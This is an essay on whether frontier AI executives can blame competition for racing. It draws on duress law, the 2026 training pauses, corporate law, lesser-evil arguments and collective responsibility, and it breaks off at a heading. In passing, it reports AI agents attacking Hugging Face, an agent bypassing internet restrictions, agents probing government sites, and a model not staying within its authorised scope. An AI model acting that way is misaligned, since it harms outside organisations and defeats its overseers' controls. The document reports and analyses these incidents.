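How much we can ask someone to bear also depends on what she would have to do to other people to avoid it. Aristotle thinks we pardon people who give in to pressure nobody could withstand, but that there are some things a man should die rather than do. Similarly, duress is no defence to murder in English law. Taking a small risk of causing a disaster isn't murder, and an executive need not ruin her firm to remove the last trace of risk. But the greater the harm she thinks her models could do, the more she should be willing to lose to prevent it. An executive who has publicly warned of severe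 harm therefore has a weaker claim that competition left her no choice.

An executive comes closest to acting under duress when her company would otherwise collapse. Even then, her staff would lose their jobs in a field where rivals are hiring, and her shareholders would lose money they had chosen to risk. We don't let a chemical plant skip its safety checks because it would otherwise close. She may argue that less careful firms would lead if hers closed, but she would then be defending her choice as right rather than claiming she was forced to make it.

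### What the companies did in 2026

Whether a frontier developer can hold back is partly a factual question, and three of them did so in 2026. Some of their pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Another affected pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

| Company and date | Decision | Stated reason | Known cost |
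|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Held back the wide release of Mythos for four months | To strengthen safeguards against misuse | Probably a large part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI, August | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | To strengthen controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face | At least two weeks of some training |
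| Anthropic, summer | Paused its riskier training environments and halted external cyber tests | To improve alignment and security | Several weeks of some training |
| Meta, by mid-September | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not known |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | To add safeguards after an agent got round its internet restrictions | A "real competitive cost", according to OpenAI |
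| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A planned flagship release |
| Anthropic, November to January | Delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks | To meet higher standards of security and alignment | At least six weeks, partly offset by smaller research projects |

OpenAI's August pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), did the company little harm that outsiders can see. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run restarted ten days after the announcement. The company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

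OpenAI set no end date for its September training pause and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that bypassed a filter during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), the Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

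Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI had planned to sell it within weeks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). About a month later, the blogger thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic clearly had the best model on offer and would stay ahead at least until OpenAI's next release. Anthropic had launched a strong model in September, so OpenAI's restraint was probably not the only reason for Anthropic's lead.

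Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned his company's delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right that companies can hold back whenever a particular model needs it, Meta can't claim that competition forced it to release a model it should have held back.

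The delay to Mythos is the best evidence against the plea that competition leaves executives no choice, because it was long and Anthropic chose it to prevent misuse. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (iXBT, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back the wide release of Mythos, its strongest model, for four months. Amodei said the company had originally planned it for February. Anthropic's revenue for the first six months of the year was still $16.3 billion, more than 13 times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company might have earned even more by releasing Mythos on time, but it was not close to ruin.

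The competitive effect of the pre-training delay is harder to judge. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he also described delays in launching models as "costly". The company has held back the general release of some newer models.

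The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's delay. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and it kept selling new models, including updates to Mythos and Fable on 9 November. Nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 or 8 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but there is no sign that they punished the company for it.

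In a passage that thezvi quotes from the second pacing essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A leader who takes credit for such sacrifices admits that he was able to make them. If he later says that competition left him no choice, he has to explain what changed.

### Could a company survive a longer stop?

The companies' defenders can reply that a few weeks prove little. Most of these pauses were short and followed an incident, and the firms that paused were at or near the front of the race. Customers and regulators may punish a company that carries on after its agents have broken into other people's computers, so pausing may have been the profitable choice. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some power for reliability, as Asianet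 Newsable's *AI Debate* reports. Several rivals also held back at about the same time, which limited how far any of them fell behind. A firm that stopped alone for two years could fall much further behind.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how long a rich company could last without revenue. The Los Angeles Times adds up about $500 billion of computing deals that Anthropic can't cancel and must pay for even if it doesn't use the computers. Some of the deals run for ten years. Spread evenly over that time, the total comes to nearly $1 billion a week. At the end of June, Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to make those payments for more than two and a half years. thezvi puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, in which case the money would last just over a year and a half. Neither estimate includes salaries and other costs.

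A company that stopped training new models could also go on selling its existing ones for a while. But many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave as soon as a rival had something much better. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

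A leading firm could probably survive stopping for several months, but if it stopped alone for several years, it might well no longer be able to compete as a frontier developer. The defenders' reply is therefore a good answer to a critic who wants one company to stop for years and says it would lose little. But it doesn't help an executive who refused to delay a release by six weeks, and executives usually have to defend decisions of that size. A start-up that would run out of money in those six weeks has a stronger case, but it could also stop building frontier models and sell something less dangerous.

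### What investors and the law require

Executives may also say that they owe it to their investors to keep up. American law gives them more freedom than this suggests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PitchBook, 2026), and so is OpenAI's main company. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of such companies must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. If directors are informed and have no personal interest in a decision, the law protects them unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Delaying a model for safety is easily within those limits. Directors of ordinary companies also have wide discretion over business decisions.

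The Delaware statute puts little pressure on directors to hold back. Only shareholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, so a member of the public who thinks a company is neglecting safety can't use it. Because the law leaves the decision to the directors, they can't claim that it forced their choice.

Public shareholders have little power to remove Anthropic's leaders for going slowly. The Los Angeles Times explains that the shares on public sale will never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, and that the seven co-founders jointly control one share with the other 50.1 per cent. The newspaper's columnist warns investors that they will have no say if management fails. Another share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of experts in AI safety and public policy, elect a majority of the board, though thezvi thinks the founders and employees together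 can overrule the trust. The founders therefore can't say that public shareholders would have voted them out for slowing down.

Shareholders can still sell, and a falling price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep employees who own its shares. This is real pressure, especially for a company whose value fell from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News. But Anthropic's leaders chose to expose it to that pressure. When the company filed its first papers in June, it had plenty of cash, and Anthropic (2026) said the step "gives us the option to go public". OpenAI put off its own share offering until 2027, as Asianet Newsable reported in September, so the timing is also partly a choice.

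The computing deals are a harder case. The Los Angeles Times attributes their terms partly to intense competition for chips, and a lab that refused to commit might not have got enough of them. Still, a company that expected to pause for safety could have tried to pay for a right to cancel, or bought less computing power. If its executives later say they have to keep training because the computers are already paid for, that constraint comes from a contract they signed.

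Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors, before they bought shares, that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company also warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI". People who bought shares after reading those warnings can hardly complain that a safety delay broke a promise to them.

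### Pressure of one's own making

Suppose the captain had overloaded his ship and sailed into a storm he knew was coming, to earn a bonus for arriving early. He would still be right to throw the cargo overboard once the storm hit, but the cargo's owner could fairly complain that he had sailed at all.

Criminal law often refuses a defence to people who brought the emergency on themselves. In *R v Sharp* (1987), a man who had joined a gang of robbers said that its leader later threatened to shoot him unless he took part in a raid. The leader killed a postmaster during the raid. The English Court of Appeal wouldn't let the man plead duress, because he had joined the gang voluntarily, knowing that it might put him under this kind of pressure.

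The legal scholar Paul Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argued for judging the act that creates an emergency separately from the act that responds to it. If a camper starts a fire that is about to reach a village, he is still right to burn a farmer's field to stop it. Refusing him a defence for burning the field would punish him for saving the village. Robinson would allow the defence and then ask what the camper was thinking when he lit the first fire. If he was merely careless, he is responsible for destroying the field through carelessness. If he lit it so that he would have an excuse to burn the field, he is as guilty as any other arsonist.

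An AI company executive might therefore be right to release a model today and still deserve blame for having put her firm in a position where it had to. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew and intended when she put it there.

Founding a rival lab is the clearest example. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he left and helped to found Anthropic, which had no revenue in 2021 and annualized revenue of nearly $4.5 billion by July 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The founders could have foreseen that another lab would add to the pressure, since Askell and colleagues had published their analysis of competition and safety while at OpenAI in 2019. But they could have foreseen this without expecting the race to become more dangerous overall. Amodei says that Anthropic adopts good practices which rivals then copy to attract staff and customers,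 which he calls a "race to the top". thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to do the same. On Robinson's approach, a founder who reasonably expected the good effects to outweigh the bad deserves much less blame than one who expected the opposite and went ahead for the money.

An executive who joined an established lab in 2025 didn't start the race, but she knew what she was joining and could probably have found other well-paid work. She therefore can't treat the competitive pressure as something that just happened to her.

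Executives can also create pressure on themselves when they raise money. If a founder tells investors that her firm will automate AI research before anyone else does, and later says they won't tolerate a delay, she helped create the expectation that now constrains her. She could have told them instead that the firm would stop if its models failed certain tests, even if that meant raising less money. Anthropic warned its investors about delays, but thezvi reads its prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan.

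Lobbying against binding rules may be the worst case. An executive who helps to defeat a law that would slow every firm down, and then says her firm can't slow down without one, has helped to create the constraint she cites. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and argued that the federal government should set such rules instead. The governor vetoed the bill the next month. An executive can reasonably oppose a bill because it is badly designed, but she should then be able to name a binding rule she did support.

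Some lobbying favors regulation. In 2025 Amodei campaigned against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as very slow to act. An executive who keeps asking for binding rules and doesn't get them has a better excuse than one who opposed them.

Anthropic's own record is mixed, however. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' summary of the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Critics said these included parts of SB 53, a Californian law that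 Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. An Anthropic policy lead soon promised to change the wording, and in November Amodei wrote that states should generally be free to go further than federal law. The draft is probably better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic was willing to accept at the time, because legislators could have made its wording law.

### "Go ahead"

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier and that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them "to agree not to build it". Asianet Newsable quotes him as adding that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. Bolt (2026) writes in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that the companies didn't need Washington's permission. Sacks prefers product liability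 to a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

Sacks is right that neither company needs a law to delay its own models, as both showed that year. He also has a point about who sets the pace, since Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two American companies dominate progress at the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up.

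The best answer to Sacks is that an agreement between two companies not to build superintelligence wouldn't bind anyone else. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about six to twelve months. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and nobody else slowed down, their Chinese rivals would reach the same point within about a year, and Google, Meta or xAI might get there sooner. Rivals that learn from the leaders' releases might take longer, but the agreement would still probably gain less time than the one or two years that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Sacks says China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, so he can't believe a promise by two American firms would prevent superintelligence.

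He may have meant it more as a test of sincerity than as a plan. In an interview the same week, he suggested that fears about AI were overblown and said "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). It is fair to ask whether the companies will give anything up before they get the law they want. But a company can pass that test by slowing down somewhat and asking for a law that would make others do the same, without promising never to build the technology. Altman has said that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'".

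Companies can also reach agreements that fall between a private promise and a law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes four options. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together in certain conditions, let one auditor test all their models and pause if any of them failed, or be legally required to test their models and pause if they found dangerous abilities. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had joined a scheme with a single auditor, a failure like GPT-6.1 Astra's could have led all three to pause, and OpenAI would not have fallen behind the other two by being honest about its tests. Antitrust law might have prevented some details of the scheme. But an executive who says she had no choice should be able to show that she proposed something like this, and say who turned it down.

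## Is taking part justified if a less careful firm would otherwise lead?

Some AI executives say they chose to race and were right to, because a less careful company would otherwise lead. They don't claim that competition left them no choice. An executive who argues this accepts that she helped cause the danger and that she acted knowingly and freely, so she meets both of Thompson's conditions for responsibility and denies only that she did anything wrong.

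This argument is riskier for her than an excuse. If it works, she deserves no blame and perhaps some credit, but if it fails, she has already conceded most of what her critics had to prove. She also has to show that her firm differs from its rivals, and the more it differs, the less convincing it is to say that a rival would have done the same.

### Staying on to prevent worse

Thompson thinks the excuse "someone else would have done it" may be acceptable if the person can also say that someone else would have done worse. His example, according to Wikisum, is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed on so that nobody worse would take his place.

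Gerstein joined the Nazi storm-troopers in 1933 but soon turned against the regime's treatment of his church. *Not guilty* (Birley, 1969), a review of a biography of Gerstein, recounts that the party expelled him in 1936 and that he went to prison twice. He enlisted in the SS in 1941 and within a year ran its technical disinfection service. His duties included delivering the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz and other camps, according to the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Kurt Gerstein*. He saw a mass killing at Belzec and tried to tell foreign diplomats, Vatican officials and the German resistance what was happening.

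Gerstein died in a prison cell in July 1945, by suicide or murder. Five years later a court in Tübingen classed him as a Nazi offender for his part in supplying the gas, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Holocaust*. JTA's *Germany Clears Former Nazi Who Sought to Sabotage Killing of Jews* reports that the court accepted that he had tried to act humanely, but thought he should have left the SS once he found he couldn't prevent its crimes. His widow won him a pardon in 1965.

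The SS committed deliberate mass murder, and no AI company is doing anything like that. But the court's reasoning applies to anyone who says he is staying to prevent something worse. He has to keep checking whether he is preventing it, and leave if he isn't. Gerstein's position did give him knowledge, and his testimony about Belzec is still essential to historians. AI companies make a similar but milder claim when they say that only a firm at the frontier can study the most advanced models and warn the public about them. That claim holds only if the firm gives the warning and somebody can act on it.

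In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (2023), a reprint of a 1960s essay, the political theorist Hannah Arendt says Germans often used this defense after the war. They said that only people who kept their posts could soften what the regime did, and that those who withdrew had cared only about their own souls. Arendt grants that this might have made political sense if they had tried to overthrow Hitler early on, since only insiders could have done it. But most of the people who argued this way were civil servants whose expertise the regime needed, not conspirators.

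Arendt's main objection is that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazis introduced their anti-Jewish measures gradually, and officials accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, without ever comparing it with the situation before the measures began.

An AI lab that judges its caution only against a rival's can keep lowering its own standards. Suppose it tests each model for six weeks and its rival tests for four. The lab can cut its testing to five weeks and still test longer than its rival. If the rival then drops to two weeks, the lab can drop to three. It has been more careful than its rival throughout, but it now does half the testing it once thought necessary. A lab can guard against this by setting a minimum in advance that doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

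Luban (2022), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, treats the choice between staying and quitting as a real dilemma. Staying may be an official's only chance to make a policy less bad, but it can also dull his sense of right and wrong, and his presence can reassure his colleagues that nothing is seriously wrong. Luban compares Bernhard Lösener, who helped draft the Nuremberg race laws, with Helmuth James von Moltke, whom the Nazi regime executed in 1945 for opposing it. Both were lawyers who stayed at their posts in the Third Reich, and both have some claim to have made things less bad. People with very different records can evidently make the same claim, so we have to judge them by what they did with their positions.

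### The chemist who says no

Arendt worries that people who stay will lose their judgement. The philosopher Bernard Williams instead asked, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), whether somebody might have good reason to refuse even if taking part would do less harm.

In Williams's example, George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would push the research forward with much more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought many of us would doubt that this answer could be right.

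Williams explained the doubt by saying that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the central commitments of his life. If he has to drop it whenever somebody else's plans make that useful, he loses what Williams calls his integrity.

George's position resembles that of a worried researcher offered a job at an AI company. Williams's argument defends people who refuse such jobs more than it condemns people who accept them. It answers the charge, which Arendt often heard, that people who refuse to take part are irresponsible. The argument is less helpful when the stakes are very high, because if George could be fairly sure that taking the job and working slowly would save a million lives, his refusal would start to look self-indulgent.

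### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), explains why he left a grant-making organisation to help Anthropic design the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

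Carlsmith doesn't believe that cures and economic growth currently justify the danger of building superintelligence. He thinks the "only viable justifications" for trying appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway, though he adds that there are bad versions of this argument, such as wanting to be part of the action. His case for Anthropic therefore depends on what other developers would do, and would fail if governments could stop them all. Carlsmith accepts this and supports a global halt, in the right form, until researchers know far more about safety. Anyone else who relies on the argument should also support one, because someone who takes part only as the lesser of two evils should prefer that nobody build it yet.

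He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm because a frontier company can do some things better than outsiders can. It can study the most capable models and publish what it learns about safety, set an example for other firms, and be believed when it says that something is dangerous. He guesses that this outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. The field looks worse to him without Anthropic, though he notes that the comparison also depends on what the company's staff would be doing instead.

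But Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do these good things when they would badly hurt its business. This is a large exception, since the most valuable thing a careful firm could do might be to stop. He thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race to do the right thing, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

If every careful firm takes part because a less careful one would otherwise lead, they will all race. A firm could avoid this by following the policy it would want every firm in its position to follow, which might mean shutting down. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they would keep racing whatever anyone else did, so a careful firm that followed such a policy wouldn't persuade them to do the same. That is a good reply about those developers, but it doesn't excuse a firm from seeking an agreement with the others.

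One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. The first reader's better point was that Carlsmith had passed over an obvious alternative, working against the companies by campaigning for a treaty to restrain them all. Showing that joining is better than doing nothing isn't enough to show that it's right. Carlsmith says that he might do more valuable work elsewhere and that much of his uncertainty is about this, but he doesn't explain his reasoning.

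Readers on both forums asked when it would be right for Anthropic to drop out. One comment under the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at the company and was speaking for himself. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would ask what a pause could achieve. The announcement might shock governments and other companies into acting, or they might laugh and carry on. In that less certain case, the lesser-evil argument depends on whether stopping alone would change anything.

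### Is building it forbidden whatever others do?

Carlsmith weighs the good that Anthropic does against the harm. Some participants in a 2025 LessWrong exchange started by Mikhail Samin denied that this kind of weighing can justify building such AI systems. Samin argued that in any other safety-critical field, ordinary professional ethics would stop people from releasing a technology that their own chief executive thought had a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction.

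A reader asked him to suppose that somebody at Anthropic puts the chance of doom at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 per cent if another company does. Taking part might then seem safer. The reply was that Anthropic might not get there first, and that other companies could still build their own systems if it did. The first reader agreed that taking part would therefore reduce the risk by less than 15 percentage points.

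Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, objects to starting with the calculation. He says there is a simple rule against building a doomsday machine, as there is against murder, and it still applies when others break it. If several people plan to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. Pace accepts that such rules are worth having because of their consequences. But people are bad at predicting consequences, so he thinks they should follow the rule even when breaking it seems to do more good.

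Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that if you don't murder Bob, he normally lives, but if one lab stops, everyone may still die because of another lab. He compared the careful lab to a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient. He also doesn't favour countries giving up their nuclear weapons unilaterally, even though keeping them risks a nuclear winter.

Pace answered that a surgeon needs the patient's consent. He came closest to accepting a lab like Anthropic when he imagined one that loudly told everyone it was building a possible doomsday machine and that the government should shut the whole industry down, and that lobbied hard for this. He still thought that lab's conduct would be morally murky. Another participant explained that such a lab would in effect be asking society for consent. Nanda thought it reasonable to expect labs to act in ways that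 would leave us much better off if every lab did the same.

The comparison with a surgeon is also weak because the labs help cause the danger by racing, and each new lab makes the race worse. But an absolute rule against taking part is hard to defend if taking part would clearly cut the risk from 30 per cent to 5, because refusing would leave everybody in much greater danger. Pace's rule is most attractive if labs can seldom know that they are in such a case, so it matters how well anyone can estimate a lab's effect on the risk.

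### When joining the race lowers the risk

Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of disaster is 30 per cent if the existing firms lead and 15 per cent if a more careful firm does. The careful firm has a one-in-three chance of leading if it enters. But its entry makes everyone hurry, which adds *s* percentage points to the risk whoever leads. If it stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it enters, the risk in per cent is

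1/3 × 15 + 2/3 × 30 + *s* = 25 + *s*.

Entry therefore lowers the risk only if *s* is below 5 points. The careful firm is half as dangerous as its rivals, but its entry can cut the total risk by at most a sixth because it probably will not lead.

In general, *s* has to be less than the firm's chance of leading multiplied by the difference its leadership would make. The limit changes a good deal with the assumptions, if the risk under the other firms stays at 30 per cent:

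| Chance that the careful firm leads | Risk if it leads | Entry lowers the total only if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 5 per cent | 8.3 points |
| One in three | 15 per cent | 5 points |
| One in three | 25 per cent | 1.7 points |
| One in ten | 15 per cent | 1.5 points |

Being careful may also lower the firm's chance of leading. The 15 per cent figure assumes that the firm stays careful while it tries to win. If it has to cut back on testing to have that one-in-three chance, and its own risk rises to 21 per cent, the limit on *s* falls from 5 points to 3.

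Nobody can measure *s* directly. It includes the engineers and computers a new firm brings into the field, the methods that rivals copy from it, the investment its success attracts and the releases that others bring forward to keep up. It should also include any later labs that the firm inspires. But the firm may also develop safety practices that its rivals copy, and if these did enough good, *s* could be negative. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more firms meant more speed even when total resources stayed the same. That is a reason to expect *s* to be positive, but the model doesn't show whether it is 1 or 10.

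The average estimate matters more here than the most likely one. Suppose a founder thinks *s* is probably 2 points, but sees a one-in-four chance that her success will set off a frantic race and raise it to 16. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 16, or 5.5 points. She would raise the expected risk by entering, even though she thinks her entry will probably help.

Once a firm is established, it has to weigh the case for taking part again. Closing would not undo all the haste it caused, because rivals would still know its methods. Its founders might therefore have been wrong to enter but right to stay, much as Robinson's camper may be right to burn a field to stop a fire he should never have lit. A firm that was right to enter may also have to leave if it becomes no safer than its rivals.

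### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

A firm's leaders know most about its plans, but they also have the strongest reasons to think well of it. Commenters on Carlsmith's essay asked why he would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He replied that the conflict of interest is real, especially for leaders, because a decision such as dropping out of the race could cost shareholders a lot of money. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and family, and to keep reconsidering the decision. An Anthropic employee thought that colleagues, status and a secure job biased him far more than his own shares did. If so, giving up the shares would leave most of the bias.

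The history of the industry should also make founders cautious about assuming that they will be more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI. Amodei and others then left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-minded company. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he also said he wanted to build safer AI. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken.

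Suppose a founder has only her own conviction to go on, and puts the chance that her firm really is the careful one at one in five. If it isn't, it is as dangerous as the others. The expected reduction in risk if her firm leads is then a fifth of 15 points, or 3 points. Since the firm has a one-in-three chance of leading, its entry lowers the risk only if *s* is below 1.

The problem gets worse if several founders skip this step. Suppose two labs enter, each adding 3 percentage points to the risk through haste, and each believing that its own leadership would halve the risk. Each has a one-in-three chance of leading, so each expects its entry to cut the risk by 2 points. If both are no more careful than the existing firms, together they raise the risk from 30 per cent to 36, though both sets of founders may have been sincere.

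Outsiders can check parts of the claim by comparing how long firms test their models, how often their systems cause incidents and whether they delay releases when tests go badly. Embedded evaluators could help. But *s* would be much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the other firms would have gone without this one.

### Whether competition has its own rules

Executives sometimes also argue that a competitor's role permits harsh conduct. A boxer may hit his opponent, and a defence lawyer may try to discredit an honest witness. A company may take its rival's customers and drive it out of business. We accept these harms because we think the contest as a whole does good.

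Arthur Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), doubts that a role can justify this much. He discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, guillotined him for the Revolution and went on to guillotine revolutionaries. Sanson could have said, as a modern professional might, that he did his job impartially and that judging the sentences was somebody else's job. Applbaum doubts that this defence is enough. An act with a professional name can still be a killing or a deception, and its victim still deserves a reason why it is permissible.

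Joseph Heath is friendlier to competition. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he defends the pursuit of profit because competition in properly working markets leads to lower prices and better products for everybody. But the same reasoning limits what a firm may do to win. It shouldn't profit from market failures, for instance by hiding defects from customers or making other people bear its costs. It also shouldn't oppose regulation that would correct those failures.

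Neither writer gives a lab much support for cutting safety tests. Rival labs chose to compete and can hardly complain about losing customers or staff to each other, but the contest could also harm people who never use AI and didn't enter it. In Heath's terms, the risk to them is a cost that the market doesn't charge to the firm, so the firm shouldn't exploit it. A trial also has a judge to keep the lawyers within the rules, whereas no one can yet stop an AI firm that puts the public at too much risk.

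An executive might reply that the public benefits from cheaper and better AI, and that elected governments have allowed the race to go on. This reply has some force for ordinary risks, such as a chatbot giving poor advice, since people accept similar risks from other products. It is much weaker for a risk of catastrophe that the executive thinks most people would refuse if they understood it.

The appeal to competition also fits badly with "better us than them". An executive who appeals to competition wants permission to do what her rivals do, but if she calls her firm the lesser evil, she is claiming that it behaves better than they do. She can use the first argument to defend poaching a rival's engineers and the second to defend staying in the race, but she can't use both to defend the same shortened test.

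### What would make the argument hold

The lesser-evil argument could justify taking part if all of the following were true:

1. Other firms would carry on without this one, and no available law or agreement would stop them.
2. The firm is safer than they are by measures that outsiders can check.
3. Its leadership would reduce the risk by enough, given its chance of leading, to outweigh the haste it adds.
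4. Its founders and staff couldn't reduce the risk more by doing something else, such as independent safety research or campaigning for a treaty.
5. It tells the public how large it thinks the danger is, and supports rules that would restrain it along with its rivals.
6. It has said what would make it stop, in terms that others could check.

Even then, the argument would justify only what the firm has to do to keep its place. It wouldn't justify releasing a model its own staff think is unsafe, unless the release itself prevented something worse.

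Anthropic relies on this argument more openly than its rivals do, and the evidence about the company is mixed. Holding back Mythos for four months and admitting outside evaluators both count in its favour. Dropping its pledge to pause counts against it, because the pledge set a minimum that didn't depend on what its rivals did. So does the draft bill it promoted in October, which would have overridden state safety rules. Carlsmith mentions evidence that some early investors believed the company had committed to not pushing the frontier. He thinks it took costly steps to hold back in its early years, but that if it made that commitment and broke it, there is reason to trust its other safety promises less.

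A firm's conduct when it is ahead is better evidence of why it takes part than anything it says when it is behind. If it is three months ahead of a less careful rival, it can spend most of that time on safety and still lead. If it instead releases every model as soon as it can to lengthen its lead, it can't explain its haste by the fear that a less careful firm would otherwise lead.

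## Who inside a firm carries the blame?

People who criticise OpenAI or Anthropic for hurrying are blaming a company, though they may only mean certain people who work there. Some philosophers think a company can deserve blame even when none of its members does. If they are right, an investigator examining a frontier developer after a disaster could correctly conclude that no individual there was to blame.

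### Can a company deserve blame?

The traditional view is that only individual people can be to blame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* recounts, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, because he thought it blamed people for what others had done. R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that groups can't have moral faults because they don't make moral choices.

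Peter French replied that some statements can be true only of groups. A team can lose a football game and a club can disband, but no player or member can do so alone. This shows that groups do things, but that isn't enough to make them blameworthy, since a flock of birds can disperse too.

French had a stronger argument in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). A company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for recognising when a decision is the company's own. If the chief executive signs a contract under those rules, it binds the company, but a promise she makes to a friend at dinner binds only her. The structure combines the work of many people into a decision that serves the company's goals, which may not be the private goals of anyone who took part.

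In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. They think we can hold it responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can get the evidence it needs to judge the options, and controls which option it takes. A frontier developer seems to qualify because it tests its models and can hold one back if the results are bad, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The AI industry as a whole doesn't qualify because it has no way of making decisions. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in *The Indian Express*, describe a race in which every company can think of itself as responsible even though the race as a whole is not.

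### A release that most directors oppose

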